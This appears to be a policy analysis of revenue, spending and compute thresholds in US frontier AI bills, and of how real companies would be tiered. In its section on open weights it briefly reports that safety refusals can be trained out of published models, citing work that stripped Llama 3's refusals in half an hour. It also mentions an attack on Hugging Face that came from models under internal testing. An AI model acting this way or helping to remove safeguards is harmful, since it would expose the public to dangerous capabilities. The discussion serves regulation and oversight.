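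Supporters of a revenue test usually argue that safety rules cost money and small companies have less of it. Anthropic made this argument when it supported SB 53, saying that smaller companies "should not bear unnecessary regulatory burdens". Anthropic was going to be above the threshold anyway, so the exemption helped its smaller rivals and not Anthropic. But it also wrote that the requirements would formalize what it and many other frontier companies were already doing, which suggests that the extra cost to those companies was modest.

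The September analysis for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection does not estimate the cost of compliance in dollars. As a rough guess, a developer might need 20 people at $500,000 each, including benefits and overhead, and another $5 million for outside testers and lawyers, or $15 million a year in total. That is 3% of revenue for a company with $500 million and 15% for a company with $100 million. If the guess is even roughly right, a company at the $500 million threshold can comfortably afford to comply, while a $100 million threshold would have strained some companies' finances.

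Revenue is still an odd measure of what a frontier developer can afford, because any company that can pay for a frontier training run has money from somewhere. The independent laboratory with $4 billion could pay the guessed compliance cost of $15 million a year for more than 250 years. A retailer with $510 million in sales and a 2% profit margin makes only about $10 million a year, which wouldn't cover that cost. The argument that developers with little revenue can't afford to comply is stronger for a university, or for a nonprofit using donated chips. New York explicitly exempts academic research at its accredited colleges and universities, whatever their revenue.

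California's statute, as posted on the California Department of Technology's website, requires the department to recommend updates to the definition of a large frontier developer so that it applies to "well-resourced" developers. A laboratory with $4 billion in the bank is well resourced by any normal use of the words, but the revenue test can miss it. The department could therefore recommend adding a spending or funding test without departing from the law's purpose, though the legislature would have to adopt it.

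### Is revenue easy to check, and does it show reach?

A better argument for the revenue threshold is that it is easy to check. Nearly every company of this size already keeps audited accounts and files tax returns, and listed companies publish their revenue. By early January a developer should know which tier it is in for the rest of the year, before it starts a new run. Under a training-cost test it couldn't know this in advance, because the price of computing power changes and the run may grow. But many leading AI companies are private. A state official can demand their accounts, but journalists and rivals usually can't check them and often rely on leaks or whatever figure the company chooses to announce.

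Revenue might also serve as a rough sign of how many people a model reaches, and so how far the harm would spread if something went wrong. This works fairly well for a company that sells only access to its models. But it overstates the reach of the supermarket group's model, because the group's $30 billion comes from food. If a developer publishes its weights, revenue can understate the model's reach, since millions of people may run it without paying the developer.

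Lawmakers can measure reach directly by counting users. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, a separate bill from the SB 315 that Pritzker signed, applies child safety rules to chatbots with at least a million monthly users if the provider and its affiliates have at least $25 million in revenue. It keeps the $500 million threshold for frontier developers. Its drafters evidently thought that the right revenue figure depends on the risk. For chatbots, the bill measures reach mainly by the user count, and the revenue figure spares very small businesses.

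Newsom's expert group worried that size tests would cover "massive, established companies in other industries" that were only experimenting with AI. SB 53 mostly avoids this because it applies the computing test first. The supermarket group in the table is covered because it went beyond experimenting and trained a frontier model.

### Dangerous models from small companies

At the September hearing, the committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked Wiener about "nefarious actors" who might have less than $500 million. Wiener answered that the bill had to strike a balance, that smaller developers would still have some obligations, and that someone who means to go rogue won't follow the law anyway. He is right that criminals would ignore a disclosure rule at any threshold. The harder case is a law-abiding laboratory with a powerful model, little revenue and careless security. SB 53 doesn't require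 such a laboratory to publish and follow a safety framework, though it would probably obey a rule that did.

Having few paying customers does not make the model safer. Thieves who copied the weights would get the same file from the independent laboratory as from the supermarket's.

Three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, made a version of this argument against SB 53. They wrote to the committee that the bill "should focus on model risk, not developer size", and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a small developer with a powerful model. Some of the largest AI developers are members of the last two groups. Those companies would have the heavier duties either way, so they lose nothing if their smaller competitors have them too. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but DeepSeek is a poor example.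 Its published figures for V3, the model underlying its well-known R1, are 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which come to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is around 3% of the computing threshold, so SB 53 would not have covered V3 even without a revenue test.

A better example is a laboratory that spends $1 billion a year on chips and staff but uses its models only internally. Some researchers would rather build a much more capable system before offering any product, and investors have been willing to fund them. Such a laboratory would stay in the lower tier as long as it had no customers. Because it had released nothing, its main duty would be to report critical safety incidents. Under SB 53, the theft of weights or a loss of control counts as such an incident only if somebody dies or is injured.

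New York's first text would have covered this laboratory once it had spent $100 million on training frontier models, and Anthropic's 2025 proposal would have covered it through the spending trigger. California left that trigger out, New York and Illinois copied California, and the June draft copied all three. Missing laboratories like this one is the most serious flaw in the $500 million test. Lowering the figure would not fix it, because the flaw comes from using revenue alone.

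### French firms with 49 employees

Any sharp threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. The best-known evidence comes from France, where many labor laws begin to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. For example, the firm must set up a works council and follow stricter procedures for large layoffs. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), by Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen, studies French firms between 1995 and 2007 and finds a bulge just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50. It estimates that the rules cost affected firms about as much as a 2.3% tax on labor.

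The same incentive exists at $500 million, but it should be much weaker for AI developers. Suppose crossing the line costs a developer $15 million a year, and the developer keeps 50 cents of each extra dollar of revenue after paying for the computing power to serve customers. Turning customers away makes sense only if revenue would otherwise have been less than $530 million, because above that the lost profit exceeds $15 million. A company growing by 50% a year passes from $500 million to $530 million in less than two months. Investors in an AI company would not accept flat sales to avoid writing a safety framework, whereas a French builder with 49 employees might be content to stay that size for decades.

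Developers have cheaper ways to stay below the threshold for a year. One with $505 million in sales could start a few contracts in January instead of December. It could also license its model to an independent distributor for a fee, so that most of what customers paid would appear in the distributor's accounts. These tricks would delay coverage by a year or two for a company near the threshold. A developer that wanted to avoid the law would do better to keep its training run just under 10^26 operations, which would remove nearly all the duties at once.

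France also had many thousands of firms near its threshold, so the economists could see the bulge. With perhaps a dozen frontier developers in the world, nobody will be able to tell from the data whether a company with $490 million in revenue was avoiding the threshold or just had weak sales. The French study is good evidence that businesses respond to thresholds, but it provides little evidence of how much distortion this one would cause.

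### Silicon Valley Bank

American bank regulation offers a comparison for the timing problem. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required stricter supervision for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 it raised the automatic threshold to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve apply stricter rules to banks above $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had more than $50 billion at the time, so the old threshold would have covered it. The bank then grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to over $211 billion in 2021, and failed in March 2023.

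The Federal Reserve published its own account a few weeks later, *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). It blamed the bank's managers first, for failing to handle basic interest-rate risk, and then its own supervisors, who saw problems but did not act forcefully enough. It also found that the looser rules had mattered. Because the rules averaged a bank's assets over several quarters and then gave a growing bank more time to adjust, the Fed's first stress test of Silicon Valley Bank was not due until 2024, a year after the bank failed.

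The preceding-year rule would cause a similar delay for a developer growing tenfold a year. Both rules use a company's past size, so they give the most time to the companies that are changing fastest, when their controls are most likely to fall behind.

A bank's assets roughly track the deposits and loans at stake, so they are a fair measure of how much damage its failure could do. The comparison with AI developers is weaker here, because a developer's revenue has no such connection to the harm its model could cause. If a test based on assets still failed to bring a bank enough supervision in time, there is less reason to trust one based on revenue.

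The Federal Reserve could also have applied tougher rules to Silicon Valley Bank without asking Congress once the bank passed $100 billion in assets. Under SB 53, no official can do the same to a developer with $400 million in revenue, even if its model is unusually dangerous. The July FRONTIER Act wouldn't allow it either, because the Commerce Department could raise the money thresholds, as Congress did for banks in 2018, but not lower them.

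## Adding a spending test and tiers

A laboratory that spends $1 billion a year on AI and sells nothing has light duties under the state laws, and would have had none under the June draft of the FRONTIER Act. The bill's sponsors fixed part of this in July. They dropped the $50 million revenue floor for ordinary frontier developers, so a laboratory with no customers would still have to report safety incidents. They also replaced the $500 million threshold for the heavier duties with a two-part test.

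Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates had both more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in "AI-related development expenditures" over the preceding 36 months. It is very large if they had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending.

Spread evenly over three years, the lower pair comes to about $17 million in revenue and $333 million in spending a year, and the upper pair to about $1.7 billion and $3.3 billion. Almost any company with a successful AI product takes in $17 million a year, so at the lower level the spending condition mostly determines which companies qualify.

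Daniel Parshall (2026), in *Congress moves at tech pace*, had called the old gap the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and cofounded Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory with no product. Parshall, who runs the Canary Institute for AI Policy, thinks the July bill fixes it. It does so for the lightest duties, but a laboratory without revenue still can't be classed as large.

### What counts as development spending

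The bill counts amounts "paid or incurred" for AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation, however the company records them. If a developer buys $1.2 billion of chips for training, its accountants might spread the cost over five years, so only $720 million would appear as an expense in the first three. The bill counts the full $1.2 billion at once, so the chips alone put the developer over the $1 billion threshold.

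The list leaves out advertising and running a finished model for customers. But developers often use the same chips to train models and to serve customers, and the bill has no rule for dividing the cost. If a developer buys a $1.5 billion cluster, attributing 60% of it to training puts its training spending at $900 million, while attributing 70% puts it at $1.05 billion. Usage logs could show the split if the regulator specifies which period to measure.

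The bill also has no rule for pricing computing time that an investor provides in exchange for shares. In such a deal, the developer gives up something of value but spends no cash.

The spending does not have to be on frontier models, so if a carmaker trained one, its spending on self-driving software would count too. Security spending also counts, so a developer at $995 million could qualify as large by spending another $5 million to protect its weights. Few companies would skimp on security for that reason, but Congress could avoid the problem by leaving security and evaluation out of the total.

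Checking a developer's spending would be harder than checking its revenue. A developer files nothing with the Commerce Department about its size until it decides it has become large, and even then the registration form doesn't ask for revenue or spending. Parshall points out that the bill gives the new office no power to issue subpoenas or demand documents. He wants every frontier developer to register. If the form also asked for sworn revenue and spending figures, the office could use them to spot a developer that had put itself in the wrong tier.

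The bill's definition of an affiliate has a drafting error that could matter more than any of this. It covers a company that controls, is controlled by, or is under common control with another "through an intermediary". Read literally, the definition excludes a parent that owns its AI laboratory directly but includes one that owns it through a holding company. A court would probably look for a way around this, because nobody could have wanted it. Adding "directly or" before "through an intermediary" would be safer.

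### Checking every month

Under the June draft, a company that passed $500 million in revenue in February would not have become large until the following January. The July bill removes most of that delay for fast-growing companies by having developers work out their tier on the first day of each month. A company that meets both conditions on June 17 becomes large on July 1. Once the law is fully in force, the company has 90 days, until September 29, to publish a safety framework, hire an auditor and register.

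The 36-month window also keeps a company from leaving a tier as soon as it cuts its budget. If a developer spends $1.1 billion evenly over one calendar year and nothing afterward, it stays in the tier above $1 billion until March 1 of the fourth year, assuming it still has enough revenue. This makes sense because the models it built and the weights it has to guard will still exist.

A developer that spends slowly and steadily can stay below the spending threshold indefinitely. At $27 million a month, its total over the three-year window never exceeds $972 million, while at $28 million a month it would reach $1.008 billion after three years.

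### What each tier has to do

Each tier adds to the duties of the one below it.

| Tier | Main duties it adds | When they start |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A public report on each new model at release; incident reports within 72 hours | The reporting channel opens within 180 days of enactment |
| Large frontier developer | A published safety framework, a yearly compliance audit, registration with a fee, and regular summaries of the risks from internal use | For the first three, a year after enactment or 90 days after qualifying, whichever is later |
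| Very large frontier developer | Continuing assessment by an IVO, with a report at least every six months | A year after the first IVO with room for a client gets its license, or 90 days after qualifying, whichever is later |

If Congress enacted the bill in January 2027, the licensing rules would be due in July 2027. If the first IVO then got its license in January 2028, the very large developers would have until January 2029 to hire one.

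The yearly audit and the IVO's assessment serve different purposes. Suppose a developer's framework promises to test each model for its ability to help someone grow a pathogen before staff use it. The auditor checks that the developer ran the test. The IVO judges whether the test would detect a dangerous model, and whether the developer's precautions are good enough if the test finds one. King compares the audit to checking that a student answered the essay question, and the assessment to judging the argument.

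So a large developer could pass its audit with a mediocre framework, though not an empty one, because the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements and review them every year. The auditor must have access to the developer's records, staff and systems. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

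An IVO would send its reports to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate the findings before the government saw them. The developer would then have 14 days to say what it has done, or plans to do, about the recommendations, and the IVO would have seven more days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. If a model's abilities changed so much that an earlier favorable finding no longer held, the IVO would have to send a new report within seven days of reaching that conclusion. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time.

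The bill is less clear about what happens when a developer's answer is inadequate. It fines a developer up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, give it access or reply to it, but does not clearly require the developer to carry out the IVO's recommendations. The Under Secretary is left to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and the top tier's practical effect will depend on those rules.

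If an IVO finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Parshall notes that this is the only mandatory route to an emergency order and estimates that it covers about five companies. The Secretary can issue an order against any frontier developer, but for smaller developers the government would depend on incident reports, tips and its own monitoring.

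### Three invented firms

All three of these firms have trained a frontier model. The revenue and spending figures are totals for the past 36 months.

| Firm | Revenue | Development spending | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research laboratory | $40 million | $3 billion | Not a frontier developer | Frontier developer only |
| Established chatbot company | $6 billion | $9 billion | Large | Large |
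| New coding company | $600 million, all in the last calendar year | $0.9 billion | Large | Frontier developer only |

The research laboratory spends three times the bill's spending threshold for a large developer, but its revenue is $10 million below the revenue threshold. It would therefore have only the lightest duties and would not need a safety framework or an auditor.

The chatbot company's revenue is well above the upper threshold, but the company won't enter the top tier until it also meets the spending test. If it ordered $1 billion of training chips, it would move into the top tier on the first of the next month.

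The change in tests helps only the coding company. Its $600 million in sales last year put it above the June draft's revenue threshold, and it could afford a safety framework. But it may not stay outside the large tier for long. If it spends $40 million a month on development and very little earlier spending drops out of the window, its total will reach $1 billion in less than three months.

The new test therefore adds some companies and drops others. It would cover a developer with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending, which the June draft would have put in its lower tier, but not a developer that sells a lot without spending much on research. That is a reasonable trade for catastrophic risk, because heavy spending on development is a better sign of how capable a company's models are than its sales are.

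### Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for regulating companies

The best-known argument for spending triggers comes from *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper by AI policy analyst Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale. They argue that the law should focus on the company that builds frontier AI rather than on any single model or use. They suggest annual spending on AI research and development as one possible trigger, with $1 billion as an example threshold.

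They argue, in part, that training compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do, because developers now improve models a lot through reinforcement learning and by letting a model work longer on each problem. Total spending includes the cost of all these methods. It also includes every training run, so a developer that splits one large run into ten small ones, each under 10^26 operations, still has all ten counted.

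A company's models also share many risks. Suppose a developer releases 12 models in a year, using the same staff, data centers and security team. If an employee can steal one model's weights, they can probably steal the others. A rule that applied to each model would require 12 reviews of this weakness, or none if every model fell below the threshold. A rule that applied to the company would require one review and could also cover research code, unfinished models and AI agents working inside the company. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They’re Saying*, welcomed the July bill partly because it would give "insight into labs-as-entities and their internal deployments".

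Spending is also predictable. A company sets its budget in advance, and a graduate student can't spend $1 billion by accident. A spending test should therefore reassure startups more than a test based on a model's abilities, which might cover them unexpectedly.

Critics can object that spending doesn't measure danger. A spending test on its own would cover a carmaker that might spend $3 billion on software that recognizes pedestrians, even though regulators don't need to check whether that software could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The July bill avoids this problem by applying the compute test first, but it then has that test's weaknesses. If Congress added a power to designate capable models below the compute threshold, $1 billion in spending could serve as a second condition, which would keep small companies out.

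A harder objection is that a small company might build something dangerous by copying a larger developer's methods or training its model on a larger model's answers. If methods became three times as efficient every year, research that cost $1 billion this year would cost about $111 million two years from now, far below the bill's spending line. Defenders of the entity-based approach can reply that the leading companies will usually reach a dangerous ability first, so the government and everyone else get some warning before it becomes cheap. That is a good argument for putting the strictest duties on the biggest spenders, but it doesn't justify exempting everyone else, because a warning only helps if someone uses the time to prepare, and some defenses against a pathogen take years to build.

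Another worry is that a regulator who can look at everything a company does may start looking into things that have little to do with catastrophe, such as what a chatbot says about politics. The July bill limits this fairly well, since the framework, the audit and the assessment all concern catastrophic risk.

The bill is a hybrid in which company size determines the tier, but most duties still apply to particular frontier models. The IVO comes closest to what Ball and Ramakrishnan describe, because it would look at the company's governance as well as its models, and the bill reserves it for companies that pass both upper dollar thresholds.

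### Twelve real companies

Figures from 2024 and 2025 are enough to place most large companies. On December 1, 2026, the bill's window would go back to December 1, 2023, so everything a company earned or spent in 2024 and 2025 would count, and later amounts could only raise the total.

OpenAI is the easiest of the private companies to classify. Press reports put its revenue at about $3.7 billion in 2024 and about $13 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, and Reuters, citing The Information, reported $6.7 billion in research and development spending in the first half of 2025. Those two amounts total $11.7 billion and leave out 18 months of the window.

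At the rate of $47 billion a year that it announced in 2026, Anthropic's sales would pass $5 billion in under six weeks. Josh You estimates that its compute spending grows fourfold each year, starting from $433 million in 2023, which implies about $1.7 billion in 2024 and $6.9 billion in 2025. Adding the almost $10 billion it spent in the third quarter of 2026 brings the total to over $18 billion. Some of this probably paid for serving customers, but if a little more than half went to development, Anthropic has passed the spending threshold, even without counting salaries or the rest of 2026.

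The big public companies have many times the revenue the thresholds require, but none reports its spending on AI development separately. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $49 billion on research and development in 2024, Meta spent $44 billion, and Microsoft spent $32.5 billion in its 2025 fiscal year. Each almost certainly spends at least $10 billion on AI over three years.

It is less certain whether Meta and Microsoft have trained a frontier model. Meta announced that Llama 4 Behemoth, its largest model in early 2025, had 288 billion active parameters and more than 30 trillion tokens of training data. By the usual formula, that is about 5.2 × 10^25 operations, or about half the threshold. Microsoft said it trained MAI-1-preview on about 15,000 H100 chips, which would need more than six months to reach 10^26 operations at the speed assumed earlier. Either company may have crossed the threshold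 since. Microsoft also owns about 27% of OpenAI, but that probably doesn't amount to control, so OpenAI's models would not make Microsoft a frontier developer.

xAI shows how much the affiliate rule can matter. Its own AI sales were small in 2025, but SpaceX, which had about $15 billion in revenue that year according to Reuters, bought it in February 2026. The bill doesn't say whether a new affiliate's earlier revenue counts. Here it makes no difference, because at that rate SpaceX would have passed $5 billion within about four months of the purchase. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that xAI was using up around $1 billion a month, much of it on data centers, so it has probably passed the upper spending line too. Outside estimates put its Grok 4 model at several times the compute threshold.

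Nvidia had $130.5 billion in revenue in its 2025 fiscal year and spent $12.9 billion on research and development, mostly on chips and related software. It meets the upper money test if designing AI chips counts as "artificial intelligence development". Otherwise, nobody outside the company can tell whether it meets the test. Nemotron-4 340B, which Nvidia released in 2024, took roughly 1.8 × 10^25 operations to train by the usual formula, so the money test matters only if Nvidia has trained a model with much more computation.

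Much less is public about the smaller companies. Safe Superintelligence has raised about $3 billion in its known funding rounds and has announced no product. Thinking Machines, which sells a service for fine-tuning models, and Reflection AI, which wants to build open-weight models, each raised about $2 billion in 2025. The last two could each have spent $1 billion by now, but neither publishes its accounts.

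Mistral, the French developer, had annualized revenue of more than $400 million in early 2026, according to the Financial Times. Mistral said it trained Mistral Large 3 on 3,000 H200 chips. These do arithmetic about as fast as H100s, so they would have taken around two and a half years to reach the compute threshold. DeepSeek's V3 was also far below the threshold. DeepSeek's founder also controls the hedge fund High-Flyer, so the fund's revenue would count if DeepSeek trained a frontier model and the law applied to the company.

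| Company | Past 10^26 operations? | Over $500 million in 2025 revenue, with affiliates? | Money test in the July bill | Likely tier in the July bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Very likely | Yes | Meets upper pair | Very large |
| Anthropic | Probably | Yes | Meets upper pair | Very large |
| Google | Very likely | Yes | Meets upper pair | Very large |
| xAI | Very likely | Yes | Probably meets upper pair | Very large |
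| Meta | Unknown | Yes | Meets upper pair | Very large, if past the compute line |
| Microsoft | Unknown | Yes | Meets upper pair | Very large, if past the compute line |
| Nvidia | Unknown | Yes | Spending depends on whether chip design counts | Unknown |
| Safe Superintelligence | Unknown | No known sales | Fails on revenue | Frontier developer at most |
| Thinking Machines | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
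| Reflection AI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mistral | Probably not | No | Revenue is enough for large; spending unknown | Probably none |
| DeepSeek | V3 was not; later models unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Probably none |

The top tier has four very likely members and two possible ones, which is close to Parshall's estimate of five companies. The exact dollar thresholds hardly matter for the richest companies, since doubling both of the upper ones would probably leave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the same tier. The choice of test matters most for the companies with "unknown" in their rows, and a journalist or a rival can't work out their tier from public information.

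### A laboratory that spends heavily and sells nothing

Because the bill's definitions use the word "both," a company like Safe Superintelligence would still be in the lowest tier if it had trained a frontier model and spent all of the $3 billion, or even $30 billion.

One of the main duties this laboratory avoids is sending regular summaries of the risks from internal use. Only large developers have to send them, but this laboratory uses its models only internally. The attack on Hugging Face came from models that OpenAI was still testing, so having no customers does little to protect outsiders.

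The heavier duties would also take effect late. Suppose a laboratory spends $12 billion over three years, opens its first model to the public on March 10, and sells $60 million of access by March 31. It becomes a large developer on April 1 and has until June 30 to publish a safety framework. By then, millions of people may have used the model for more than three months. The report it publishes on March 10 has to describe any risk assessments it made under its framework, but that part could be blank because it doesn't need to have a framework yet. If its sales then ran at $400 million a month, it would be about another year before they passed $5 billion and it had to hire an IVO.

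The bill might cover such a laboratory sooner because it doesn't define "gross revenues", which could include interest. A laboratory with $1 billion in the bank at 4% interest earns $40 million a year, or $120 million over the three-year window. Accountants usually keep interest separate from a technology company's revenue, but a regulator that counted it would classify many well-funded laboratories as large, whether or not they sold anything.

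King would change the upper test from "both" to "either", so a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue or at least $10 billion in spending would need an IVO. That would cover the laboratory, but also some companies that don't need so much attention. The table compares his proposal with a spending-only test, again for companies that have trained a frontier model.

| Company, over 36 months | Both (July bill) | Either, for the top tier | Spending alone |
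|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with no revenue and $12 billion in spending | Frontier developer only | Very large | Very large |
| Supermarket group with $90 billion in revenue and $0.2 billion in spending | Frontier developer only | Very large | Frontier developer only |
| Chatbot company with $6 billion in revenue and $9 billion in spending | Large | Very large | Large |

A spending test alone gives the most sensible result in all three rows. Under King's version, the supermarket group would need the most demanding oversight because of its large food sales.

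The revenue condition also doesn't seem to protect anyone who needs it. Without it, the only companies that would move to a higher tier are those that have spent at least $1 billion on AI with no more than $50 million in revenue, or at least $10 billion with no more than $5 billion in revenue. None of them is poor, and if complying costs about $15 million a year, as guessed earlier, three years of compliance would take 4.5% of a $1 billion budget. A university or a nonprofit with a huge donation might deserve different treatment, and Congress could exempt it by name.

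The bill doesn't need revenue as a measure of release to decide who should guard their weights or watch their own agents. The sponsors may have wanted revenue as a sign that a company's models had reached the public, but the duty to publish a report already depends on release.

### Coverage in the newer bills

Hashim and colleagues compare the powers in the revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act draft and the MONITOR Act, but give no compute, revenue or spending thresholds for any of them, so the July figures may not apply to the November revision. The revision keeps the IVOs, so it needs some rule for which developers must hire one. The first thing to check in its definitions is whether that rule still includes the word "both".

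A mistake in the coverage rule would have more serious consequences in the other two bills. A research laboratory that the July bill puts in the wrong tier goes without an audit and an outside opinion. If the SAFE AI Act's test missed the same laboratory, no government evaluator would examine its models before staff started using them, and the laboratory would not have to keep to any limits on how fast those models improved.

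The MONITOR Act's approval requirement applies only at release, so it might not affect that laboratory for years, whatever the act's thresholds are. But for a developer about to launch its first product, requiring a license would help with the delay in the July bill, because the government would examine the model before the first customer paid for it. This assumes the act doesn't also require revenue before it applies.

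## Startups, mid-size firms and open-weight developers

The June draft and the July FRONTIER Act set computing and financial thresholds high enough to exclude most startups and most developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. But a developer that crosses the thresholds has the same obligations whether or not it publishes its weights.

### No exemption for open weights

The definitions in the U.S. House of Representatives' text of the July bill do not exempt open-source or open-weight models, and publishing a model's weights counts as deploying it.

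The American Action Forum describes provisions in the June draft that would support maintainers of critical open-source software and fund security studies, including studies of model-weight security. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", both size categories, among the draft's defined terms. Hashim and colleagues mention no open-source exemption in any of the three newer bills.

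The European Union's AI Act expressly exempts developers that release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source license, with its weights public, from some of the technical documentation that other developers must prepare. The exemption ends if the model poses systemic risk, which the act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations, so it gives the largest open models little help.

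An American exemption for open models would need to define "open" carefully. Many developers publish weights under licenses that limit commercial use, and few publish their training data. If publishing the weights were enough to qualify, a developer could avoid writing a safety framework for a risky model by letting anyone download it.

### Four developers

The bills treat small developers very differently depending on what they build. The table compares four invented companies under the two congressional texts and a framework that Anthropic published in June. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's framework would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies that have over $500 million in AI-related revenue or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. The table treats both dollar amounts as annual.

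| Company | June draft | July bill | Anthropic's June framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup with $8 million in yearly revenue that sells tax software built on another firm's model | No duties | No duties | Not covered |
| Business-software firm with $800 million in yearly AI revenue; trained its own model with 4 × 10^25 operations | No duties | No duties | Covered |
| Open-weight laboratory with $10 million in yearly revenue and $200 million in yearly AI spending; trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations | No duties | Frontier developer only | Not covered |
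| Technology giant with $100 billion in yearly revenue and $15 billion in yearly AI spending; published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations | Large | Very large | Covered |

The tax startup has no duties, but the law could still affect it. If the Secretary of Commerce suspended the model its product runs on, the product would stop working that day unless the startup had a second supplier. Higher prices are a much smaller worry. If compliance costs a developer $15 million a year, the rough guess used earlier, that is about 0.03% of sales at Anthropic's announced rate of $47 billion a year.

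The business-software firm shows how much the choice of computing threshold matters. It has plenty of money for a safety team, but its model is below 10^26 operations, so Anthropic's framework covers it and neither congressional text does.

The laboratory is the hardest case. Under the July bill, it would have to publish a report when it released the weights and report serious incidents, but it wouldn't need a safety framework, an audit or an outside assessment. The June draft wouldn't have required even the release report.

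A very large developer has the full set of duties even if it publishes its model's weights, but only for models above the computing threshold. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, after training its 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens, using roughly 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Neither congressional text would have required a report on that model, regardless of Meta's revenue, but Anthropic's framework would have covered it.

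### Why exempt the smaller ones?

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A developer needs about the same lawyers, testers and paperwork for a model with a thousand users as for one with a hundred million. For the laboratory in the table, compliance costs of $15 million a year would be one and a half times its revenue. The laboratory also gives its main product away, so it can't raise the price to cover these costs.

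That argument supports exempting the laboratory from the heavy duties, but it gives little reason to exempt it from the light ones. Writing a report at release and staffing a phone line for incidents might take one or two employees, which a laboratory that spends $200 million a year can afford.

Anthropic gave another reason when it endorsed California's SB 53, writing that startups and smaller companies were "less likely to develop powerful models". This is true of startups in general. But SB 53's revenue test matters only for companies that have already trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, which means they have already developed a powerful model.

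The argument from competition is better. When a developer publishes its weights, any cloud company can offer the model, and competition among those companies pushes the price toward the cost of running it. The tax startup benefits even if it never uses an open model, because its supplier knows it could switch. If new rules drove out the open-weight developers, the startup would have to buy from one of a few closed developers.

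Researchers also need open weights. With the weights, they can study what happens inside a model, alter it, and rerun the same experiment years later. Through an online service, they see only the model's answers, and if the developer changes or withdraws the model, nobody outside the company can repeat the work.

These arguments came up in July 2026, when the Trump administration considered limiting open-weight models. Nvidia organized an open letter against the idea (Masnick, 2026). OpenAI and Google signed it a few days after its release. Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not sign, but said it opposed a ban. Masnick, who writes for Techdirt, responded that Anthropic wanted to ban everything that makes open models good.

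Both sides of that argument had a commercial interest in it. Nvidia sells chips used to run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed models, which free open models undercut on price.

### Published weights can't be recalled

The main objection to exempting small developers is that a model is equally dangerous whoever trained it. If a small laboratory and a large company both publish models that can help someone grow a dangerous virus, a terrorist will download whichever works better, regardless of the developer's revenue.

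Publishing the weights also weakens the safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. In *Badllama 3* (2024), Dmitrii Volkov removed the refusals from the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 in about half an hour on a single GPU. Filters outside the model don't help either, because users who run the model themselves can leave them off.

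Most of the July bill's tools work badly once a smaller laboratory has published a model's weights. An emergency order can't retrieve the copies, and the laboratory couldn't monitor misuse, so its incident reports would depend on news coverage. Checks are most useful before publication, but the bill requires only large developers to have a safety framework, which includes testing and review before deployment, so the smaller laboratory's report could truthfully state that it had done no risk assessment.

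Carelessly publishing a model could also weaken the rules for everyone else. The bill counts a model's help with a weapon as a catastrophic risk only if the help "is not publicly available". Once the laboratory's model is on the internet, a larger developer might argue that the same help from its own model no longer counts because it is publicly available. The drafters partly anticipated this in a separate exclusion for public information, which applies only if people can get the information from "a source other than a foundation model". A court might read the weapons clause the same way, but it would be safer to add those words there too.

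Congress could ask less of small developers in general but still require a test before anyone publishes the weights of a frontier model. The government's testing center could run the test for free, which would spare small developers most of the fixed cost. Testing would delay a small developer's release by some weeks, perhaps six, but the developer would keep its exemption from audits and assessments. That delay seems reasonable because published weights can't be recalled, although it could grow to six months if the center has too few testers.

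### The gap between open and closed models

How much this matters depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones. In late 2024, the research group Epoch AI estimated the lag at about a year. In October 2025, using its capabilities index, it put the average lag at about three months. In late 2026, the best open-weight models come from China and still trail by some months.

These estimates are rough. An open model can match a closed one on popular benchmarks and still be worse at long, messy tasks. Public comparisons also leave out the stronger models that the leading companies haven't released, so the best open model trails the best model in existence by more than three months.

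Even so, a lag of three months to a year is short. If a closed model could find serious flaws in banking software in January, an open model might be able to do the same sometime between April and the following January. If the rules bound only the leading closed developers, banks would have those three to twelve months to patch their systems before the open developer's precautions mattered as much as the leader's.

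### Could American duties reach Chinese developers?

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) states that "Chinese labs are now the global default for open-weight AI". It proposes an American safe harbor for open weights, a rule that would protect developers from legal trouble if they met certain conditions.

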